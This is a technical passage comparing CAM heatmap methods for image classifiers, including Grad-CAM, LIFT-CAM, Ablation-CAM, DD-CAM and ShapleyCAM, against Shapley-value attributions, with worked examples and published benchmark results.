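| Swin-L | 48.09 | 29.43 | 42.52 | 34.48 | 42.82 | 67.14 |

The correction improved ADCC by 8 to 21 points, far more than on any convolutional network. This is the best evidence in the study that the second-order term matters when the head is strongly nonlinear. Even so, the corrected maps scored only about as well as maps with random weights. ShapleyCAM scored 0.2 points higher than random weights on Swin-B and lower on the other three.

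The only methods that clearly beat random weights are those that set negative products to zero before adding the channels, and the Shapley argument doesn't support that step. Cai suspects that these methods merely find the most prominent object. If so, a high ADCC doesn't show that a map is close to the Shapley values.

Cai's visual comparison has a similar problem. Cai judged ShapleyCAM's maps to be the most complete on photographs run through VGG-16, noting, for example, that they covered the faces of an owl and an ostrich. But this coverage shows how well the maps locate an object, and Cai insists elsewhere that locating an object is different from explaining the model's output.

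### The missing comparison with sampled Shapley values

Cai didn't compare any of the maps with Shapley values estimated by sampling, although the theorems are about how close the maps are to those values. Such a comparison would take little computation, because the layers before the feature maps run only once. For a network with 49 positions, adding the positions in 1,000 random orders takes 49,000 evaluations of the head. When the head is GAP and a linear layer, each evaluation only adds a few stored numbers and recomputes the softmax. Each evaluation takes longer for VGG-16 or the last block of a Swin transformer, but a graphics card can process many coalitions at once.

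Even the simpler check described earlier, whether the signed map adds up to the right total, would expose an error like the threefold one in the threshold example. For a nonlinear head, this check takes one extra evaluation, with every activation set to zero.

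## Treating channels as the players

In 2021, four years before Cai's paper, Jung and Oh compared CAM methods with sampled Shapley values, but they divided the credit among whole channels rather than positions. CAM heatmaps are weighted sums of feature maps, and the feature maps are fixed once the network has processed an image, so a method can choose only the weights. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* proposes using each channel's Shapley value as its weight.

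### The channel game with a linear head

An absent channel has zeros at every position, and the payoff is again the logit. If $F^k$ is the mean of channel $k$, a head with GAP and a linear layer gives

$$U(S) = b^c + \sum_{k \in S} w_k^c F^k .$$

Channel $k$ adds $w_k^c F^k$ to every coalition, so this is its Shapley value. In the "dog" example, the channels have means of 1 and 2 and weights of 3 and 1, so their Shapley values are 3 and 2. These add up to 5, the whole logit. With these values as weights, the map is

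$$3A^1 + 2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 8 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{whereas CAM gives} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After rescaling, the two neighbouring positions have a value of 0.67 instead of 0.33. The heatmaps differ even though the network and the photograph are the same and the Shapley values are exact in both games.

The difference arises because activation enters the channel map twice. The map's entry at position $j$ is $\sum_k w_k^c F^k A_j^k$, so the weight on each channel's activations already includes that channel's mean activation. Doubling channel 2's activation everywhere would double its contribution to the logit but quadruple its contribution to the map.

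The channel map therefore depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. Suppose someone multiplies the weights and constant of the filter behind channel 2 by 10, and divides the linear layer's weights for that channel by 10. The predictions and CAM stay the same. The channel's Shapley value is also still 2, but it now multiplies activations of 40, so the neighbours get 80 while the top left position still gets 12, and the hottest spot moves from the top left to the neighbours. This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that always give the same output should get the same explanation. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lists it as a general requirement for explanations.

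Dividing each channel's credit among its positions in proportion to their activations avoids the double counting. All of channel 1's activation is at the top left, so its credit of 3 goes there. Channel 2's credit of 2 splits evenly between the two neighbours. The four positions therefore receive 3, 1, 1 and 0, which are their Shapley values in the position game.

So CAM's entries, divided by the number of positions, are Shapley values, while in the channel map only the weights are. After the same division, the channel map's entries add up to 7 rather than to the logit of 5, so they can't be the credits for their positions. The axioms justify the weights of 3 and 2, but not multiplying each weight by its feature map afterwards. Jung and Oh argue that because a CAM is linear in the feature maps, the explanation should be a linear function of which channels are present. This supports sharing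 credit among channels, but it doesn't justify the multiplication. The channel map is easier to defend as a picture of where the influential channels are active.

### Sampling, ablation and LIFT-CAM

VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer and several fully connected layers after it, so its channel values have no simple formula. Jung and Oh estimate them by sampling, in a procedure they call SHAP-CAM:

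1. Run the photograph through the network once and store the feature maps.
2. Put the channels in a random order.
3. Start with every channel at zero and restore them one at a time, running the head after each step.
4. Credit each channel with the change in the logit when it returns.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each channel's credits.

Each order takes about 512 evaluations of the head. Two methods need less work.

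Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, remove one channel at a time. If $y^c_{-k}$ is the logit without channel $k$, the weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{y^c - y^c_{-k}}{y^c}.$$

As Jung and Oh point out, the numerator of the Ablation-CAM weight is a single marginal contribution, the amount a channel adds when it arrives last. The Shapley value averages the channel's marginal contributions over all orders of arrival. The denominator is the same for every channel, so it doesn't affect the rescaled map if the logit is positive. With a linear head, a channel's contribution doesn't depend on when it arrives, so Ablation-CAM gives the same rescaled map as the channels' exact Shapley values.

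Fu and colleagues use a version of Ablation-CAM that divides by the channel's total activation instead of the logit. They prove that this version gives the same map as Grad-CAM on networks with GAP. The two versions of Ablation-CAM can therefore disagree even with a linear head. In the "dog" example, one makes the neighbours two thirds as hot as the top left position, and the other makes them one third as hot.

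LIFT-CAM, which Jung and Oh propose for practical use, needs only one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a reference value, here zero. At a ReLU, DeepLIFT replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the reference. LIFT-CAM then sums DeepLIFT's credits over each channel's positions.

The threshold head from earlier, $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, shows how the methods differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now be two channels, each with a single position, with activations 5 and 1. From the reference, the ReLU's input rises from −4 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The output rises by one third as much as the input, so each channel's credit is one third of its activation, which gives 5/3 and 1/3.

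| Method | Credits at (3, 3) | Total | Credits at (5, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| LIFT-CAM | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.67, 0.33 | 2 |
| Ablation-CAM, before dividing by the logit | 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 3, 3 | 6 | 5, 1 | 6 |

LIFT-CAM's weights always add up to the difference between the logit and its value with every channel set to zero, so they satisfy efficiency. Jung and Oh also prove in their supplement that the weights are proportional to the Shapley values when the head is linear. For other heads, as Cai notes, LIFT-CAM's accuracy is limited by DeepLIFT's.

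### How close the weights come to the Shapley values

Jung and Oh treated the SHAP-CAM weights computed with 10,000 orders as the true values for VGG-16. They measured the cosine similarity between these and each method's weights on 500 images each from ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO (photographs of everyday scenes).

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
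| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |

The reference seems reliable, because when Jung and Oh repeated the 10,000-order procedure, the average similarity between runs was at least 0.9998 on all three collections. With a single order per run, it was 0.876 on ImageNet and 0.384 on PASCAL VOC. With a linear head, even single-order runs would agree perfectly, so the channels evidently interact, and much more strongly in the network trained on PASCAL VOC.

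If the sampling errors are independent, these figures suggest that LIFT-CAM's single backward pass is roughly as accurate as averaging three or four random orders on ImageNet, and eight or nine on PASCAL VOC. Ablation-CAM takes about as many evaluations as one random order but is more accurate. Kernel SHAP did poorly on ImageNet with 512 samples (0.708), presumably because a regression with 512 unknown weights needs far more samples than that. With 5,120 samples it reached 0.994.

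LIFT-CAM gets worse when more of the network lies between the feature maps and the logit. On ImageNet, its similarity fell from 0.980 at the last convolution to 0.924 one convolution earlier and 0.879 two earlier.

Jung and Oh attribute Ablation-CAM's slightly lower similarity to its failure to satisfy efficiency. That can't be the whole explanation, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale and depends only on how the credit is divided between the channels. In the threshold example with activations of 3 and 3, Ablation-CAM's total is twice the correct one, but the similarity is exactly 1.

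### What Grad-CAM's 0.489 counts against

Grad-CAM's weight for a channel measures how fast the logit changes with the channel's activations, whereas the channel's Shapley value is the amount of the logit credited to it. The two can differ even when Grad-CAM is exact, meaning that its map entries equal the positions' Shapley values. In the "dog" example, the map is exact, but the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 while the channels' Shapley values are 3 and 2, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.965. If the channels had means of 0.1 and 10 instead of 1 and 2, the similarity would fall to 0.34, and the map would still be exact.

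The result for XGrad-CAM suggests that this mismatch explains much of the low figure. Fu and colleagues chose XGrad-CAM's weights so that each channel's entries in the map would add up, as nearly as possible, to the fall in the logit when that channel is removed. The weight times the channel's total activation should therefore approximate Ablation-CAM's numerator, and Ablation-CAM had a similarity of 0.972. But Jung and Oh compared XGrad-CAM's weight alone, which had a similarity of 0.406. Fu and colleagues' derivation also omits some terms that they found to be small only on average, over 1,000 images, so the approximation may be poor for some channels. Multiplying the gradient-based weights by total activation before the comparison would have shown how much of the low figure the mismatch explains, but Jung and Oh don't report doing this.

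The 0.489 shows that the average gradient is a bad way to rank VGG-16's channels by how much they contribute, but it doesn't measure how far Grad-CAM's map is from the position Shapley values. There are other reasons to distrust Grad-CAM on VGG-16, such as the heat it put on the part of the image that the masked network couldn't use. But Ablation-CAM put almost as much heat there, so accurate channel weights hardly reduce that fault.

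### Whether better weights give better scores

Jung and Oh also tested whether maps improve as their weights approach the Shapley values. They computed Average Drop, Increase in Confidence and Average Drop in Deletion on 1,000 images from each collection. The table shows Average Drop as a percentage, and lower values are better.

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP-CAM, 1 order | 28.16 | 22.93 |
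| SHAP-CAM, 10 orders | 27.54 | 17.53 |
| SHAP-CAM, 100 orders | 27.48 | 16.71 |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 25.49 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 17.49 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 17.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 |

All three scores improved with more orders on all three collections, and the version with 100 orders beat every other method. The gain was small on ImageNet and much larger on PASCAL VOC, where single orders had disagreed most. These results are decent evidence that removing noise from the channel weights helps.

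The comparison between methods gives less support for a link between accurate Shapley values and better scores. On PASCAL VOC, Score-CAM's weights were much further from the Shapley values than Ablation-CAM's, but its Average Drop was 8 points better, possibly because maps that reveal more of the photograph score better on it. Ablation-CAM did better on the other two scores. On ImageNet, SHAP-CAM with one order had a better Average Drop than LIFT-CAM, although its weights were probably less accurate.

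LIFT-CAM also had the best insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet among the methods that don't use sampling. These scores don't depend on the overall amount of heat in the map. Its insertion score was 0.471, against 0.469 for Ablation-CAM and 0.443 for Grad-CAM. In their review, Eshghi and colleagues credit LIFT-CAM with a better way of assigning the weights but don't consider any one method superior in general.

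Networks with a linear head are the most informative for comparing the two games, because both sets of Shapley values are then exact. On ResNet-50, Jung and Oh report an Average Drop of 13.21% for the channel map and 15.80% for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. But XGrad-CAM, which is identical to Grad-CAM at the layer before GAP, scored 13.36%. At least one of the latter two maps must have come from a different layer or a nonstandard implementation, so 15.80% may not be the score of the exact position map.

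*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, averaged over ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM both had an ADCC of 80.1%, as they should at the layer before GAP, and Ablation-CAM had 78.0%. Grad-CAM also had a lower Average Drop than Ablation-CAM (15.3% against 19.2%), although its maps had more heat. This looks like a fairer test, and it slightly favours the position map. Oddly, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM had different scores for Increase in Confidence, which can't happen if their maps are identical.

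Desai and Ramaswamy controlled for map size by keeping the same number of pixels for every method. When they kept the hottest 20% of pixels on ResNet-50, the class probability fell by 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. When they kept the hottest 30% on VGG-16, it fell by 38.9% with Ablation-CAM and 43.4% with Grad-CAM. So ablation helped mostly on VGG-16, where the head isn't linear. Grad-CAM++ did far worse on VGG-16, with a fall of 60.0%. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute its better results in the original paper to its larger maps.

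### Shap-CAM, which uses positions

In Zheng and colleagues' *Shap-CAM*, the players are the positions of the last convolutional layer, and the map consists of their Shapley values, with no channel weights. Despite its name, it is not Jung and Oh's sampling procedure. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) incorrectly describes Shap-CAM as a way to weight feature maps.

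Shap-CAM uses the class probability as the payoff and gives absent positions the average value of the feature map instead of zero. Zheng and colleagues estimate the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders of the positions.

In a network with GAP, if each replaced position is filled with its channel's own average over the image, replacing every position leaves all the channel means unchanged. The network then gives the same output with no positions present as with all of them, so by efficiency the credits must add up to zero. With the logit as the payoff, the "dog" values would be 1.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −1.25, which are the usual 3, 1, 1 and 0 minus their mean. Such a map shows where the evidence is stronger than average, but not how much there is in total. The credits need not add up to zero in VGG-16, because its fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions.

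On 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, Average Drop was 28.0% for Shap-CAM, 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The probability rose on 31.8%, 30.6% and 19.6% of the photographs, respectively. The three methods ranked in the same order on PASCAL VOC. Zheng and colleagues limited how many pixels each map could reveal, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Jung and Oh, who reported an Average Drop of 31.9% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

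Shap-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM in the localization test. On VGG-16, 40.45% of Shap-CAM's heat fell inside the annotated box, compared with 39.95% for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-18, the figures were 41.28% and 40.90%. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a larger one's heatmaps as well as its outputs. Adding Shap-CAM maps to the training reduced the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 5.68% to 5.37%, while Score-CAM maps reduced it to 5.42%.

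These experiments show that sampled position values can make good heatmaps by the usual measures. Zheng and colleagues don't report how closely Grad-CAM's entries match the sampled values, a comparison that would have tested the approximation directly.

### DD-CAM and minimal sufficient sets

DD-CAM looks for a small set of channels that is enough to keep the prediction, rather than sharing the credit among all of them. Khadka and colleagues call a set sufficient if the network still predicts the same class when every other channel is set to zero, and 1-minimal if removing any single member would change the prediction. For vision transformers, the units are patches instead of channels.

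The search uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink an input that makes a program fail. The algorithm sets a group of channels to zero and discards the group if the prediction stays the same. When it can't discard any group, it tries smaller ones. If only channels 2 and 4 out of eight are necessary, the algorithm can discard channels 5 to 8 together, then channel 1, then channel 3. Each remaining channel's weight is the fall in the logit when that channel is removed from the set, divided by the sum of these falls. As in the channel game, the weight then multiplies the whole feature map.

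In the "dog" example, channel 1 alone gives logits of 3 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", so it is enough to preserve the "dog" prediction. Channel 2 alone gives 2 and 4, so the network would predict "cat". DD-CAM therefore keeps only channel 1, and its map highlights only the top left position, even though channel 2 supplies 2 of the 5 units of the "dog" logit. This is reasonable for finding what secures the prediction, but it doesn't divide credit between the channels.

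DD-CAM's result may also depend on the order of the search. If two identical channels are each sufficient, it keeps one and drops the other, while the symmetry axiom requires equal credit for both.

For linear heads, Khadka and colleagues test each channel only once. This doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal set, although they say it does. Suppose the predicted class has one rival, and three channels change its lead by 2, 2 and −3, for a total lead of 1. Removing either of the first two channels would change the prediction, so the algorithm keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either of the other two could now be removed as well, but the algorithm has already tested them. Whether removing a channel changes the prediction depends on which other channels remain, even though their contributions to the logits don't interact.

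On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, DD-CAM had an average ADCC of 80.9% on the networks with linear heads, slightly above Grad-CAM's 80.1%. On three VGG networks, the scores were 78.7% and 74.4%. On two vision transformers, where self-attention follows the chosen layer, DD-CAM scored 79.9% and Grad-CAM 17.2%, but Score-CAM scored highest of the three at 81.0%. ADCC rewards small maps, and DD-CAM's maps had less heat than Grad-CAM's in all three groups. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the overlap with radiologists' boxes was 26.3% for DD-CAM, 18.1% for the next best method and 6.0% for Grad-CAM, though this measures location rather than faithfulness.

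### What each method costs

The table gives the approximate computation each method needs for one photograph on VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 channels and 196 positions. The earlier layers need to run only once for all of these methods.

| Method | Units | Work after the feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | channels | one forward and one backward pass |
| LIFT-CAM | channels | one backward pass, plus forward passes for the photograph and the reference |
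| Ablation-CAM | channels | 512 evaluations of the head |
| SHAP-CAM, 100 orders | channels | 51,000 evaluations |
| Shap-CAM, 10,000 orders | positions | 2 million evaluations |
| DD-CAM | channels | growing with the square of the number of channels at worst |

In practice, DD-CAM runs much faster than its worst case. In Khadka and colleagues' timings, it took about 1.5 times as long as Ablation-CAM on the VGG networks and about the same time on the networks with linear heads. It was still 166 times slower than Grad-CAM on the VGG networks and 64 times slower on those with linear heads.

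Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider one forward pass per channel too much computation for wide layers. Using positions as the players often takes less, because deep layers tend to have many channels on a small grid. ResNet-50's last feature maps have 2,048 channels but only 49 positions, so going through the channels in random order takes about 42 times as many evaluations of the head as going through the positions.

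## From feature-map positions to image pixels

CAM assigns credit to positions in a feature map, which the network computes from the whole photograph. The heatmap displays these credits over the photograph, so a user will probably take a hot patch to mean that the pixels there raised the score. Exact Shapley values for the positions don't establish that, because the claim about pixels concerns a different game, in which the players are regions of the image.

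### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a position is the set of pixels that can affect its activations. A 3 by 3 filter applied to the photograph has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and a second such filter on top of it widens this to 5. After a pooling layer the field grows faster, because one step on a coarser grid spans more pixels. If layer $\ell$ has filters of width $k_\ell$ and stride $s_\ell$ (how many cells the filter moves at each step), the width of the field is

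$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{\ell-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1.$$

For the last convolution of VGG-16, this gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide. Each position lines up with a 16-by-16-pixel square but can depend on an area about 150 times as large. This is why the top five rows of the feature map in the masked VGG-16 described earlier still depended on 170 of the 224 pixel rows. At the end of ResNet-50, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, so a central position can depend on every pixel of the photograph.

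Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have more influence because more paths through the network connect them to the feature-map position. With two stacked filters of width 3 and equal weights, the five pixels in a row have influence in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 2 : 1. Trained weights can produce a different pattern. CAM often locates the object, which suggests that activations mostly reflect the pixels at the corresponding image location, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

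### What enlarging the grid assumes

Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Assigning the cell's credit to those pixels assumes that the evidence came from them and not from elsewhere in the cell's receptive field.

Bilinear interpolation also assumes that evidence changes gradually between cells, so the map looks the same whether the object has a sharp edge or fades into the background.

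Enlarging the map also changes its total, because each cell now covers about 1,024 pixels. Dividing by 1,024 restores the sum, but the results aren't Shapley values for pixels. Those generally have a different sum because their baseline is different. When every feature-map position is set to zero, the head outputs its bias. A blank image passes through all the earlier layers and usually produces nonzero feature maps, so its logit generally differs from the bias.

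### A patch that gets its neighbour's credit

A small linear network is enough to separate the two games. Suppose the image has two patches, an empty one with $p_1 = 0$ and another with $p_2 = 1$. The first position of the feature map combines both patches, and the second uses only its own:

$$a_1 = p_1 + p_2 = 1, \qquad a_2 = p_2 = 1, \qquad y = a_1 + a_2 = 2.$$

The head is a sum, so with a zero baseline the positions have exact Shapley values of 1 and 1. But as a function of the patches, the score is $y = p_1 + 2p_2$, so the patches have Shapley values of 0 and 2. The map therefore assigns half of the score to the first patch, which is empty.

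Small changes to the example make the disagreement worse.

| Patches | Score | Position values | Patch values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | $a_1 + a_2 = 2$ | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| 1 and 1 | $a_1 + a_2 = 3$ | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 0 and 1 | $a_1 = 1$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the second row, the patches rank in opposite orders in the two games. In the third, the heatmap highlights only the empty patch. Both sets of values are exact in every row, so the error comes from treating one game's values as the other's.

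For a linear network, this is easy to fix by multiplying each patch by the score's gradient with respect to it. For the first score, the gradients are 1 and 2, and the products are 0 and 2. Real networks have ReLUs below the feature maps, so patches can interact even when positions don't. If $y = a_1 = \max(0,\, p_1 + p_2 - 1)$ and both patches are 1, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.5, but CAM gives the whole score to the first position. Exact credits for affine heads take little computation only because the position game leaves out these earlier layers.

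### Grad-CAM and Shapley values on a vision transformer

In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) compared Grad-CAM with Shapley values for image regions. They used a small Vision Transformer, ViT-T, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, one from each class. The players were 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the payoff was the log-odds of the class, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. They dropped absent patches instead of painting over them, which a transformer allows because its input is a list of patches. They estimated the Shapley values with a sample size of 200.

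They then revealed the patches in order of credit and recorded how often the network classified the image correctly. With 4% of the image visible, or about eight patches, it classified 25% of the photographs correctly when the patches were ranked by Shapley values and 2% when they were ranked by Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is at a disadvantage here because self-attention lets every position draw on every patch from the first layer, so a position may have little to do with the patch it lines up with. Sumiyasu and colleagues report similar results for ResNet-18, although this explanation applies less well to that network.

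The paper's own method, MoXI, reached 90%. It repeatedly adds the patch that most raises the network's confidence, given the patches already chosen. This is close to what the test measures, so its higher score is unsurprising, but the gap between 25% and 90% also reflects how Shapley values work. They give each patch one number, averaged over coalitions of all sizes, and the patches with the highest numbers may repeat the same information.

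Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players hold numbers and the payoff is the sum of the distinct ones. With players holding 2, 2 and 1, the payoff is 3. The player with 1 always adds 1. Each player with a 2 adds 2 if it joins before the other and nothing otherwise, so all three have a Shapley value of 1. Picking two players by Shapley value could therefore select both 2s, for a payoff of 2, although a 2 and the 1 would give 3. Similarly, a heatmap of Shapley values divides credit according to the axioms but does not identify the smallest set of regions that would be enough for the network to predict the class.

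Hiding patches produced a similar ranking of the methods. Accuracy fell to 16% when the top 10% of patches selected by MoXI were hidden, but only to about 79% with those selected by Grad-CAM. MoXI used a separate search for this test.

### Regions that follow the picture

Square patches cut across objects. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) instead builds regions by repeatedly merging neighbouring areas, starting from single pixels and favouring pairs with similar colours. The merges form a tree with the whole photograph at the top, and the method divides credit down the tree. At each split, a region's credit is the average of what it adds with and without its sibling present. The method uses its forward passes to split the regions with the most credit.

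The result is an Owen value, which Rashid and colleagues use as an approximation of the Shapley value. The two can differ because the Owen value depends on how the tree divides the image. Suppose the payoff is 1 when regions A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise. All three regions affect the payoff in the same way, so each has a Shapley value of one third. But if the tree first separates C from A and B, the Owen values are one half for C and one quarter each for A and B.

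In one experiment, they applied the method to a ResNet-50 and 574 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, replacing absent regions with uniform grey. They compared it with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP's partition method, which cuts the image into rectangles. Across seven experiments with different models and tasks, their method generally had the best scores for insertion, deletion and overlap with the outlines. They describe its ResNet-50 maps as similar to Grad-CAM's but without the blur.

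Twenty people also ranked four maps for each of four photographs. The colour-based tree came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangular version in 6%. The two tree methods use the same game-theoretic rule for sharing credit, so the difference in their popularity evidently comes from the shapes of the regions.

### Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM beside image-level methods

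In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) compared Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM with Shapley methods applied to the image. In their own method, the players are connected bright or dark shapes in the photograph, and absent shapes turn mid-grey. The payoff is the logit, and Kernel SHAP estimates the credits from 1,024 coalitions. They tested three networks on the ImageNet validation set and on 5,000 images from each of four other collections.

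The table gives the areas under the insertion and deletion curves for ImageNet. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion. Superpixels are small image regions of similar colour.

| Method | Units | ResNet-50: insertion | Deletion | ViT-B/16: insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | grid positions | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.416 | 0.408 |
| ShapleyCAM | grid positions | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.369 | 0.440 |
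| Kernel SHAP | 50 superpixels | 0.749 | 0.227 | 0.818 | 0.291 |
| ShapBPT | colour-based tree | 0.802 | 0.182 | 0.866 | 0.215 |
| MorphoSHAP | shapes | 0.881 | 0.131 | 0.892 | 0.165 |

(The paper's ImageNet averages over the three networks don't match its figures for the separate networks, which the table uses.)

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM came fairly close to Kernel SHAP. It had a better insertion score on satellite photographs (0.552 against 0.478) and tissue images (0.371 against 0.307). On the vision transformer, its ImageNet insertion score was about half of Kernel SHAP's. This fits the earlier finding that Grad-CAM performs poorly when self-attention follows the chosen layer. MorphoSHAP's scores aren't directly comparable with Grad-CAM's, because the test inserts and deletes whole shapes for MorphoSHAP.

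Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM have identical figures for ResNet-50 on all five collections, as the theory predicts for the logit at the layer before GAP, where the second-order correction is zero.

They are also identical on ConvNeXt-Tiny, for a less obvious reason. In the standard implementation of that network, a normalisation step after the pooling cancels any overall scaling of the pooled values. Doubling every activation leaves the logit essentially unchanged and halves its gradients, which implies that $X_D^\top H = -U'(X_D)$. The corrected weights are then

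$$U'(X_D) - \tfrac{1}{2}X_D^\top H = 1.5\,U'(X_D),$$

and rescaling the map removes the factor of 1.5. On the vision transformer, where the correction can change the picture, ShapleyCAM did better than Grad-CAM on two collections and worse on three.

In one study, 43 participants saw part of a photograph, chosen by one of four methods, and had to name the object. The visible part always had the same area. Participants were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP and 85.6% with ShapBPT. But when they compared the heatmaps side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15.2%.

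All three studies compare the maps' test scores, not the credit each method assigns. Grad-CAM's insertion score on ResNet-50 could be close to Kernel SHAP's even if the two methods divided the logit quite differently. A direct check would treat the 49 image squares beneath ResNet-50's grid as players and correlate their sampled Shapley values with the CAM entries. Sampling 100 random orders would take 4,900 forward passes through the whole network for each photograph.

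### Bounding the exact values

Sampling estimates a Shapley value, while the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues computes guaranteed bounds on it by bounding whole groups of coalitions at once. Suppose region A always adds exactly 1 when region B is absent, and between 0 and 0.4 when B is present. The coalitions without B and those with B each carry half of the weight in the Shapley formula, so A's value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Splitting the coalitions with B into smaller groups would narrow this range.

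Bounds like these could settle some disputes about a heatmap without calculating exact Shapley values. If the ranges for two regions don't overlap, the region with the higher range has the larger Shapley value. If the credit a map gives a region falls outside that region's range, it isn't the region's Shapley value in that game.

In the earlier handwritten-digit example, the algorithm explained the score for "4" on an image of a 2, with black pixels as the baseline. The bounds showed the pattern of credit after 25 seconds, and the values were exact after 34 seconds. On a data table with 60 features, the algorithm did not reach exact values, but within 13 seconds the bounds put every value within 10% of the network's output.

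The digit network has only two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 filters. For larger networks on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, Boetius and colleagues allowed up to two hours. They didn't test anything near the size of a ResNet-50 on full photographs, so sampling remains the practical choice for the networks that people usually explain with Grad-CAM.

### The choice of baseline

Even exact Shapley values for image regions depend on what replaces an absent region. In the two-patch example with the score $p_1 + 2p_2$, suppose 0 is black and 1 is white.

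| Absent patches become | Patch values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| black (0) | 0, 2 | 2 |
| grey (0.5) | −0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| white (1) | −1, 0 | −1 |

With a white baseline, the white patch that supplies the whole score gets no credit, because replacing any region that already matches the baseline changes nothing.

The effect is visible on the 200 real images for which Prabhakaran and colleagues varied MorphoSHAP's filler. The insertion score was 0.875 with mid-grey, 0.822 with a blurred copy and 0.786 with black, while the deletion score ranged from 0.186 with white to 0.337 with black. They describe the method as robust, but these differences are larger than the gap between Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP on ResNet-50. The filler changes both the explanation and the test, so the scores don't show which filler is best.

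Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this freedom makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless, because the axioms single out one answer for each game, but researchers have turned the same prediction into many different games. They use the name Baseline Shapley for the version that replaces absent features with fixed values. Cai's position game is an example, with zero activations as the fixed values.

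SHAP's original definition instead averages the prediction over cases that share the known feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In almost all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 equally often, but in one very rare case both are 5. The prediction for that case is 25, and the average prediction is about 2.5. Either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ is enough to identify the case, so each feature gets half of the difference, about 11.25, whereas baseline Shapley gives $x$ zero.

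They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version also gave credit to the seven unused features. If each feature value occurs only once in the data, it gives all features equal credit, whatever the model does. Photographs are an extreme case, because the exact pixels of a patch rarely occur in another picture. A usable conditional method for images therefore has to treat similar patches as matches or generate plausible replacements.

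### Unrealistic inputs

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to features the model doesn't use, but their defenders have a good reason to accept this. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, notes that filling in features independently produces combinations that never occurred in training, such as a photograph with half of its patches painted grey, and that the model's output for these has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that fixed baselines overemphasise the model's algebraic form at the expense of the statistical structure of the data.

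The two sides are partly answering different questions. An ignored feature should get zero if the question is which inputs the function uses. But if we want to know what we can learn about the prediction from each known feature, then $x = 5$ is informative, because we can infer from it that $y$ is 5. The second approach needs a distribution that is typically unknown and has to be approximated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. An error in a generated patch could then be mistaken for a fact about the classifier.

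CAM with an affine head avoids part of this dispute. Setting half of a feature map's positions to zero may create a map that no photograph could produce, but each position adds the same amount to every coalition, so the credits don't depend on how the head behaves on such maps. Moving the game to the pixels loses this advantage but gives players that a user can recognise.

### What people want to know

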